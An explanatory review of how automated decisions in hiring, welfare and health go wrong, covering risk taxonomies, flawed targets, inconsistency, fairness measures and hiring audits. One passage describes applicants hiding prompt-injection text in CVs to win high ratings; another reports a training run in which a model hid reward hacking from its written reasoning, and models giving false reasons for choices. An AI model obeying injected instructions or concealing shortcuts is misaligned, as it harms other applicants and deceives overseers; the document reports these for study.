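Most of the categories relevant to automated decisions fit under eight headings. The table below compares the four broad reviews with three of the harm-based schemes. "Yes" means that a scheme has a category for the risk, and "in part" means that a category covers some of the risk or includes it among other things. "No" means that the scheme has no such category, though the problem may still come up elsewhere.

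| Risk | Slattery and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues (2026) | McLean and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues | Abercrombie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Yes | No | Yes | No | In part | No | Yes |
| Unequal treatment | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | In part | In part |
| Opacity | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Privacy | Yes | In part | No | No | In part | In part | Yes |
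| Security of the system | Yes | In part | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Over-reliance and lost agency | Yes | No | Yes | No | In part | Yes | No |
| Unclear accountability | In part | In part | No | In part | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

No risk appears in all seven columns. Unequal treatment and privacy come closest, with five each. Both are missing from the McLean review and the 2026 Safety Report because those two sources have a narrower scope.

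Error, over-reliance and loss of control each appear in four columns. For loss of control, these are the four broad reviews; none of the harm schemes has a category for it. Abercrombie and colleagues chose to concentrate on near-term, documented harms, which largely excludes loss of control because most authors treat it as a future danger.

Only one scheme has a category for opacity, and none has one for accountability alone, but neither is a minor problem. Opacity does not fit naturally in a list of harms because a missing explanation may do an applicant no harm if the refusal was right, though it can stop her from finding the mistake if the refusal was wrong. An auditor who worked only from categories of harm could record every wrongful refusal at a bank without checking whether anyone there could explain them. Uuk and colleagues treat both opacity and unclear responsibility as sources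 of risk.

Coverage is just as uneven in the much larger MIT collection. Slattery and colleagues found that frameworks cover between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains in their taxonomy. The average is 8, so an organisation that relies on one typical framework will miss about two-thirds of them. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, appear in 7% of frameworks, or about five of the 74, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3%. Slattery and colleagues suggest that future taxonomies may need to cover the rare categories better. Older frameworks can also contribute to low counts, since their authors had less reason to write about interacting agents before organisations began to use them.

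### What recurrence proves

Counting categories is reliable only if authors use the same word for the same thing, and the five schemes in the table that cover privacy do not all describe the same problem. The MIT coders would file a leak of patients' records under privacy but government surveillance under malicious use, though the people under surveillance might call it an invasion of privacy. Shelby and colleagues discuss lost control over personal data partly under representational harm, because a system that guesses someone's gender takes away their choice about what to disclose. In the AIAAIC scheme, privacy fits most easily under human rights.

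A more serious objection to counting how often a risk appears is that taxonomies borrow terms and categories from earlier work. Shelby and colleagues used "allocative harm" and "representational harm" as search terms because researchers already used them widely, and then made both into main categories. They also found 14 kinds of representational harm in their sources but adopted the sub-types of an earlier taxonomy about image tagging, to keep terms consistent. This helps researchers understand one another, but it also made established terms more likely to become categories.

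Other schemes also share sources. The language-model taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which was the MIT team's starting point, also informed the work of Chen and colleagues. Abercrombie and colleagues compared their nine harm types with eight other schemes, including one by Shelby and colleagues. Counting their own, they found psychological harm in eight of the nine schemes and loss of autonomy in four. Two members of their group, Delaram Golpayegani and Harshvardhan Pandit, also co-wrote *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. If ten frameworks list discrimination because one influential paper did, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than ten, and it doesn't show how often discrimination happens.

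Auditors can still use the agreement across the literature, because they can check for a risk without knowing how common it is. A hospital that wants to buy a CV-ranking tool could use the table to ask the supplier how often the ranking is wrong and for whom, whether staff can find out why an applicant came 60th, and who has the authority to correct the ranking. An obvious question is harder to forget with a list that many authors support, even if they copied parts of it from one another.

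A checklist of recurring risks is better used as a minimum than as a complete audit, because people may not look for risks beyond it. Shelby and colleagues warn that a taxonomy can limit practitioners' imagination and draw attention away from harms it leaves out. Ease of use is also uncertain. Abercrombie and colleagues' volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents while refining their scheme, but had not yet tested it with people outside the group.

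### Present harms and advanced AI

Loss of control is missing from the harm schemes partly because a different group of researchers studies it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The safety papers included preprints from laboratories' and individual researchers' websites because the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Ethics researchers have long studied injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate risks from future AI capabilities.

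Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined ideas from both. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Another 72 were classed as acknowledging the other field while pursuing a separate agenda, and 32 as trying to discredit it. Fifty-nine, fewer than 2%, were classed as "critical bridging", which means looking for common problems while being open about disagreements.

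"Disengaged" sounds more hostile than the evidence warrants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score whatever the reason. A technical study of errors in credit data could count as disengaged even if its author had never thought about AI safety. The result is good evidence that papers in one field rarely discuss the other, but weaker evidence that researchers avoid doing so on purpose.

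The two fields share some concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Yet opacity and accountability are among the risks that the classifications in the comparison table cover least. These problems also persist in more capable systems. A bank that cannot reconstruct why it refused a loan faces much the same difficulty whether it used a statistical model or an AI agent, although the agent may have taken many more steps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on such problems, without expecting the two communities to merge or agree on values. Their study shows that such work exists but is rare, and did not test whether it leads to better safeguards.

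### How privacy and security fail

A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to predict its training text, and it can memorise fragments of that text, including personal details. Chen and colleagues cite a recent estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Not all of this would be personal, and an outsider could not necessarily extract it, so the figure is a poor guide to how much private information leaks. Still, an employer who trains a model further on old job applications should expect it to retain some of what applicants wrote.

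What a system infers about a person facing a decision may matter more to them than the data it retains. A model might infer that an applicant has young children from a gap in her CV and a volunteer post at a playgroup, even though she chose not to mention them. Chen and colleagues report that filters for personal data can reduce direct leaks but cannot prevent indirect inference. Slattery and colleagues count even correct inferences of sensitive information as a compromise of privacy, so making a model more accurate can also make it more intrusive.

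AI also makes it easy to combine records. The European Commission describes a background-check system that draws on certificates, employment history, social networks, online information and, where the law permits, financial data. The recruiter may receive only a score or a label such as "medium risk". An applicant may have willingly shared each piece of information for some other purpose, and may find it hard to learn which one led to the label.

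Security failures let outsiders influence a decision. With language models, the best-known method is prompt injection, which means putting instructions into material the model will read. The model receives its operator's instructions and the document together as text, and cannot always distinguish commands from the rest. A job applicant can exploit this by adding text to a CV that a person would not notice but that instructs the screening system to give a high rating. A fixed scoring formula does not have this weakness because it uses only the values in its fields, although applicants can still lie in those.

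Chen and colleagues note that prompt injection ranks first in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) widely used list of security risks for language models. They also cite research showing systematic attacks on applications that connect a model to other tools and data. Neither the ranking nor the research measures how many applicants try to manipulate screening systems, or how many succeed. When an applicant succeeds, it harms other applicants as well as the employer, because a shortlist has limited places.

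Chen and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including a check on every action an agent tries to take. A simpler precaution for a CV screener is to give the model only the text a human reader would see. Employers who reject every CV containing hidden text could punish honest applicants whose software left it there by accident. Removing hidden text still leaves visible instructions in place, and a recruiter will notice those only by reading the CV.

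## How do automated decisions go wrong, and can their reasons be checked?

Most wrong decisions involve no attacker. An organisation can have a system predict the wrong thing, give it too little evidence, or keep using it after circumstances have changed. Language models can also answer the same question differently at different times, or guess when they lack the information. Each fault needs its own remedy. A hospital that is predicting the wrong outcome needs to choose a better one, because a more accurate model would still predict the wrong thing. That remedy won't help a recruiter whose model ranks the same CV 10th on Monday and 60th on Tuesday.

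### Predicting the wrong thing

Organisations seldom have data on exactly what they want to know, so they predict something they have recorded instead. ImpactPro, a tool from the health company Optum, selects patients for extra care. It is supposed to find those with the greatest medical need, but it predicts their healthcare costs. People with poor access to care cost less than equally ill people with good access, so the tool ranks them too low even when its cost predictions are accurate. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a mismatch between the target, which the model predicts, and the construct, which the organisation wants to know.

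Past decisions can distort the target too. Suppose a child protection service has records of 100 families with the same history. It investigated and supported 80 of them, and eight of those came to its attention again within six months. It left the other 20 alone, and ten of those came to its attention again. A model trained on all 100 families estimates the risk at 18%, because 18 of them returned. But a hotline worker deciding whether to act needs to know the risk without help, which is 50%. The model's estimate is lower because support reduced the risk among the 80 families who received it.

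Statisticians write the recorded facts about a family as X, the recorded outcome as Y, and the outcome the family would have had without help as Y(0). The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help, but the model has learned E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever the service used to do. The simplest fix is to train only on families that received no help. This works if some families of every kind received no help and if, among families with the same recorded facts, who got help didn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. If experienced workers could hear from a caller's voice which cases were worst, and helped those, then the 20 untreated families were safer than is typical for families with the same recorded facts, and even 50% underestimates the risk without help.

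Language models now write much of the code for such predictors. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether that code avoids the problem. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for child welfare, healthcare and job training, varied how much the request explained, and repeated each version 30 times. They then checked whether the code in the 9,240 responses would estimate the outcome without intervention. The table gives the share of responses that did so when the request described only the general setting and the data, and when it also explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions.

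| Setting | Older models, basic request | Newer models, basic request | Older models, with explanation | Newer models, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The newer models, from around September 2026, can clearly solve the problem but often don't unless the request points towards it. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better in the job training setting because its dataset is famous in research on cause and effect, so the right method may have been in their training data. They also cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. An analyst who leaves the choice of target to the model may therefore not correct it afterwards. The experiment covers only one way of choosing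 a bad target. In the healthcare setting, even the responses that passed predicted cost rather than need.

### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues object to a whole class of systems they call predictive optimization, which use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. One example is a college that admits applicants based on the first-year grades a model predicts for them. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count, because no model learned the rule. Training a model to copy the college's admissions officers doesn't count either, because the model imitates past judgements instead of predicting an outcome.

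They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and life insurance. They argue that seven flaws recur:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A high bail amount, set because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The target differs from what the organisation cares about.
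- The training data differ from the people the system will judge.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately, with or without machine learning.
- Performance differs between groups in ways that technical adjustments do not cure.
- Proper appeals use up the savings that justified automation.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, and so rewarded them for neglecting their health.

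All eight systems showed concrete or partial evidence of every flaw. "Partial" often means that the developer disclosed little or that nobody had studied the system, so the evidence is uneven. One of the clearer examples of disappointing accuracy is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that the tool rates a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, an independent study in 2021 found a score of 0.63.

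Defenders of prediction reply that the usual alternative is human judgement, which is noisy, expensive and biased, and that a judge who sets bail by intuition never has to write down what she is trying to achieve. They add that fixed rules tend to be crude and that agencies rarely test whether they work. Wang and colleagues take these arguments seriously, but answer that well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, match machine learning on a range of tasks. They also dispute the claim, by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others, that many policy decisions need only a forecast, as when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. They object that decisions about bail, loans and investigations change the lives of the people concerned, whereas carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain.

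The seven flaws that Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) find in predictive optimization show that these systems fall short of what their sellers promise, but not that the people they replace would do better. A judge setting bail also makes predictions, also overlooks the effects of bail, and is harder to audit than a model. The abstract of the February 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the journal abstract describes concerns that "cause it to fail on its own terms". The later claim is easier to defend because it compares the systems with their promises without comparing them with people.

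Their practical proposal, that developers should have to justify a system before using it, still holds despite the objection, because a bank that believes its model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers can test both on the same files, while a rejected applicant can't. All four authors have since co-written *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* with a much larger group (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), on the gap between forecasting an outcome and choosing what to do about it.

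A language model that ranks CVs by "suitability" doesn't fit the definition well, because nobody has trained it to predict a particular outcome for these applicants. Some of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to it, but it is also harder to evaluate. If a model predicts who will leave within two years, the employer can at least compare its predictions with who has left by then.

### Deciding on thin evidence

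Researchers can work around the missing outcome by writing CVs for which the right answer is known in advance. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 job advertisements and had language models write CVs that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made better and worse versions by adding or removing one, two or three relevant qualifications. They gave a screening model two CVs, and it could pick one or decline to choose. For other pairs, they reworded the same CV and otherwise changed only signs of race and gender, so the right response was to decline.

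When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the best models picked the stronger one 98% or 99% of the time. When they differed by only one, GPT-5 picked the stronger candidate 83% to 90% of the time, depending on which model had written the CVs, and the small GPT-4o-mini did so 50% to 59% of the time. For the median model, 93% of errors were unnecessary abstentions, in which it chose neither candidate, and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. Castleman and colleagues consider abstention the safer error because a person can then look at both files. A model can't abstain if the employer demands a complete ranking.

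On real CVs from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. When the candidates were equally qualified, most models still chose one over the other in more than 10% of pairs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and since the newer and larger ones did better, current models may well make fewer of these mistakes. But a good result in this test is only a minimum requirement, because real candidates rarely differ by a single addition to an otherwise identical CV, and the study cannot show who would do the job well.

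Interviews raise a different problem because an omission is easy to mistake for incompetence. Suppose a pharmacy technician says that she once "sorted out" a prescription error but doesn't explain how. Her answer doesn't show whether she can handle errors safely, but a model that must score every answer may give hers a low mark because the explanation is missing.

Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested ways of separating the two. He generated 540 interview answers in software engineering, customer support and operations. Some contained good evidence of a skill, some described bad practice, and some left out information an assessor would need. Each came in three wordings. In the final test of 216 answers, he compared the model's recommendations with reference judgements he had prepared largely with AI.

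A method that scored the answers made a recommendation in 71% of cases, and three of its 154 recommendations differed from the reference. A method that classified the evidence as positive, negative or insufficient made a recommendation in 93% of cases, and nine of its 200 differed. Seven of those nine concerned answers written to contain too little evidence. A third version also checked quotations and withheld a recommendation unless all three wordings of an answer led to the same one. It made a recommendation in 85% of cases, and seven of its 184 differed from the reference. The requirement that all three wordings agree held back 11 recommendations on its own, ten of which had matched the reference.

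Requiring more consistency had considerable drawbacks and caught few errors. The simplest method had the lowest rate of disagreement, partly because it left more of the hard cases undecided. None of these figures measures accuracy in hiring, since the applicants were fictional and the same family of models wrote both the answers and most of the reference judgements. The experiment does show that error rates mean little unless the supplier also reports how many cases the system declined to decide. Deferring a decision helps the technician only if someone then asks her how she resolved the error.

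### Changed conditions and rare events

A system can also be wrong about people who differ from those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places where courts use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. Its risk thresholds are therefore much too low in those places, and courts detain people unnecessarily.

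Fraud detection illustrates the effect of rarity. Suppose an agency receives a million benefit claims, 1% of them fraudulent. Its test catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags 58,500 people. Only about 15% of them (9,000 ÷ 58,500) have committed fraud, and the other 85% are false positives. There are so many honest claimants that the small percentage flagged by mistake outnumber the fraudsters caught, even though the test catches most fraudsters. If the agency then uses the same test in a region where fraud is ten times rarer, the share of flagged people who are guilty drops to under 2%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem because the test classifies about 95%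 of the million claims correctly, while a system that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 99%.

How much harm 49,500 false positives do depends on what the agency does after a flag. If an official spends 20 minutes checking each flagged file before anyone contacts the claimant, the checks take 19,500 hours and most honest people never notice. If the agency demands repayment without this check, it saves those hours, but 49,500 honest people have to prove their innocence.

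A system that uses a language model can also change when the provider replaces the model, whereas a scoring formula stays the same until somebody edits it. The benchmark paper *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) had to leave out one of the models used to write the benchmark, because Google had since retired that model and redirected requests to its successor. An employer that had tested a CV screener built on the old model could have ended up using the new one untested.

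### Inconsistent answers and guesses

The benchmark measures whether models get easy questions right every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One task, for example, is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

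The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passed the 16-answer test for 92.4% of the groups. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% correctly on a single try but passed for only 63.0% of the groups. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed for about 23% (0.912¹⁶). It passed for more because its errors clustered on particular questions.

Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking again can expose an error that the model makes only some of the time. But if the model gets an applicant's CV wrong every time, the recruiter will see the same wrong answer however often they run it.

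The questions were not decisions about people, and Kelly and colleagues chose ones that some model had already got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the top nine models passed the 16-answer test on 83% to 97% of the text-only groups. Individual volunteers, working without calculators or other tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, a smaller share than the leading models did on a single try.

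*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measured how often screening decisions changed when only the presentation of a CV changed. For the language models tested, the rates ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%, and models that judged candidates better did not always make steadier decisions. The models it names are small, freely available ones such as Llama-3.1-8B, which are much weaker than current leading models, though a small employer might well choose one because it is cheap.

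A wrong answer does less damage if it is marked as uncertain. Kelly and colleagues had another model label the wrong answers in their benchmark and found that the tested models had declined to give a definite answer in only about 4% of them. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The company with the most reliable model in this test also had the lowest rate of expressed doubt. The study did not label correct answers, so these figures do not show whether expressed doubt is a useful warning. Still, a hospital would want its model to report when it does not recognize an applicant's foreign certificate.

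### What an explanation would have to show

An applicant can challenge any of these errors only if she can find out what happened. A useful explanation would name the facts that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. It would have to be true of the system, not merely plausible, and detailed enough for her to correct a wrong entry or dispute a rule. The hospital's fixed formula makes this easy, since the pharmacy applicant can see that a domestic certificate would have got her an interview. A letter in which the hospital says it "carefully considered her qualifications and experience" meets none of these conditions.

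A language model's explanation is itself generated text and may be untrue. Castleman and colleagues found that some of the reasons models gave for choosing between equally qualified candidates were false, such as "better formatting" where the formatting was much the same. In Zhang and Coston's experiment, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses to the basic request mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes but left the problem in the code. Most of those responses openly warned of the limitation. When the request explained the setting, 0.15% of the newer models' responses contained outright misleading descriptions, down from 8.1% of the older models'.

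Requiring a model to quote its evidence provides only a limited check on its reasons. Alsayed used a program to check whether the quotations given for each judgement appeared in the candidate's answer. Of 648 assessments, 608 passed, and most of the rest needed no quotation. Passing this check rules out invented quotations, but it does not show that the quoted sentence supports the judgement or that the model would have judged differently without it.

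Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Training can make this reasoning an unreliable check on what the models are doing, even though reading it seems more direct. The evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and looked for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task.

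During the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less. The run was small and not part of any production model, but if an employer trained a screening model not to mention age in its reasoning, age could still affect the ranking without appearing in the text.

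Testing the model's behaviour is a more dependable check than reading its stated reasons. The hospital could submit the pharmacy applicant's CV 20 times with her foreign certificate and 20 times with a domestic one. If she makes the shortlist four times with the foreign certificate and 15 times with the domestic one, the certificate affects the decision, whatever reasons the model gives. Repetition is necessary because the model might give different answers to the same CV. The test reveals only effects that somebody thinks to look for, and the applicant cannot run it without access to the system.

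### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In two government schemes, neither of which involved a language model, flawed systems operated on a large scale and the people they accused could not easily dispute the accusations.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the scheme divided a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. His average income is correctly calculated as A$1,000 a fortnight, but applying that average to the fortnights in which he earned nothing creates a debt he does not owe.

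He then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Tribunal members hearing appeals had rejected income averaging in individual cases as early as 2017. Those decisions remained unpublished, and the government did not appeal against them but continued to use the method on everyone else.

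The Dutch tax authority used a trained model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should examine. According to Wang and colleagues, the algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud, many on the basis of incorrect data, and the cabinet resigned over the affair. This account blames the algorithm too much, because the model helped to decide who came under suspicion, but the law and the officials made the consequences ruinous. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the December 2020 report of the Dutch parliamentary committee of inquiry, described an all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit. The committee criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority.

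More capable systems would not remove these dangers. A language model can examine every claim in a country as easily as averaging could, and an agency that treats its output as proof will again leave honest people to find the evidence. A system able to read payslips could have prevented the particular mistake in Robodebt, because it would not have needed to spread a year's income evenly. But anyone who read the averaging rule could see what was wrong with it, and a tribunal could reject it based on one person's file. A tribunal would probably need results from many people's files to find a comparable fault in a language model, and a claimant normally has only her own.

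## Do AI systems decide unfairly between groups of people?

AI systems often treat groups of people differently, but which group is disadvantaged varies between systems. A tool that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care overlooked sick Black patients. In two large hiring audits from 2026, most language models slightly favoured women and applicants with distinctively Black names. Whether a difference is unfair depends on how fairness is measured, and a system usually can't satisfy several reasonable measures at once. Human decision-makers have biases too, and a few studies measured both human and AI bias.

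### How a system comes to treat groups differently

A model that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudices of the people who made them. For example, Amazon's internal recruiting tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts. Removing gender from the application form would not have fixed the problem, because a hobby, a former school or a career break can also reveal a person's gender.

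Information of this kind is a stand-in variable, or proxy. Developers can remove proxies, but many are also useful. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of parole, where the number of a prisoner's previous offences may help predict reoffending but can also reflect racial bias in policing. Developers then have to choose between discarding most of their data and keeping data they know to be biased.

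Ignoring a characteristic such as race can also make a model less accurate for the people this was meant to protect. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a model of disease risk that did not use race and underestimated the risk of Black participants. One likely reason is that their family history records were less complete, so a blank entry was weaker evidence of good health. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk, and 74.4% after the researchers added race to the model. A clinic that used the race-blind version to decide whom to screen would have missed some of the people who most needed screening.

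After language models learn from general text, developers train them again to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This later training can remove old biases or add new ones.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

ImpactPro ranks patients by predicted cost instead of medical need, and is the standard example of a tool whose badly chosen target disadvantages one group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared such scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its extra-care programme, and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

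The tool did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this gap to unequal access to care. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions.

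The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a real tool would have to predict. The researchers also trained new models. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The second model was only moderately worse at finding expensive patients, as the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first.

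Doctors made the final decision about many of these patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures do not show whom the doctors would have chosen without the tool, because the doctors considered only patients it had already selected.

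The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. A hospital may need far less data to notice such a fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify the least biased target in a similar dataset from a sample of 1,024 patients.

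### Three measures of fairness that conflict

By one measure ImpactPro was fair, because a given score implied the same future cost for a Black patient as for a White one. Even when everyone agrees on the target, different measures can give different answers. Three are common:

- Equal selection rates: the system selects or flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: among people who should be flagged, the system misses the same share of each group, and among people who should not, it wrongly flags the same share.
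- Equal predictive value: when the system flags someone, it is right equally often in each group.

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to decide which applications to investigate. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants. Half of Group A's applications contain a serious error, compared with a fifth of Group B's. Statisticians call these shares base rates. The model flags 80% of the faulty applications and 20% of the sound ones in both groups, so its error rates are the same for each group.

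| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 500 | 200 |
| Faulty and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Sound but flagged | 100 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| Flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The model fails the other two measures. It flags more of Group A, and its flags are right 80% of the time in Group A but only half the time in Group B. Flags are right less often in Group B because the groups start from different odds of a fault, and a flag multiplies those odds by the same amount in both groups, 80% ÷ 20% = 4. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 in Group A and from 1:4 to 1:1 in Group B.

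The agency could make flags equally reliable by flagging people in Group B more strictly. If the model flagged 64% of the faulty applications in Group B and 4% of the sound ones, 128 of its 160 flags would be right, or 80%. But someone with a sound application would then be five times as likely to face an investigation in Group A as in Group B. Raising Group B's selection rate to 50% would be worse, because the agency would investigate at least 300 people whose applications were sound.

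Each measure addresses a different concern. An honest applicant wants to know her chance of being wrongly investigated, which depends on the error rate. An investigator wants to know how seriously to take a flag, which depends on its predictive value. Selection rates are most useful when the records are suspect, for instance because officials have always looked harder for faults in one group. US employment regulators use a loose version, under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

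Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar conflict for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
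- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. All three can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true.

Critics of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend, found that it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for Black and White defendants. Both were right, because scores generally cannot be equally calibrated and have equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved a version of this result, stress that it applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the tool with human judges would not avoid the conflict.

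*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows, using COMPAS, that an agency can keep its scores calibrated and separately set its yes-or-no decisions so that error rates are equal across groups. This solves only part of the problem, because the same decision is still correct more often in one group than in another. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that equal error rates and equal predictive value cannot both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, as in the table.

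### Testing language models with paired applications

To compare error rates or predictive value, researchers have to know which decisions were right. They don't need to know this for a paired-application audit, in which they submit two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compare the responses. Economists first used the method on human employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical applicants with distinctively Black names. In a 2022 experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a smaller gap, of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

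Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the 2022 design to language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and generated four pairs of candidates for each. A model was given the role of hiring manager, saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether it would offer a phone interview. This produced 24,024 Black–White pairs for each of 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, and 48,048 male–female pairs for each of 13.

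The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. It accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, and treated the two alike in the other 94%. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black applicants, two favoured them by margins that could be due to chance given how many models the team tested, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of 12 later models favoured women and two showed no gap.

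| Model | White minus Black callback rate (points) | Male minus female callback rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

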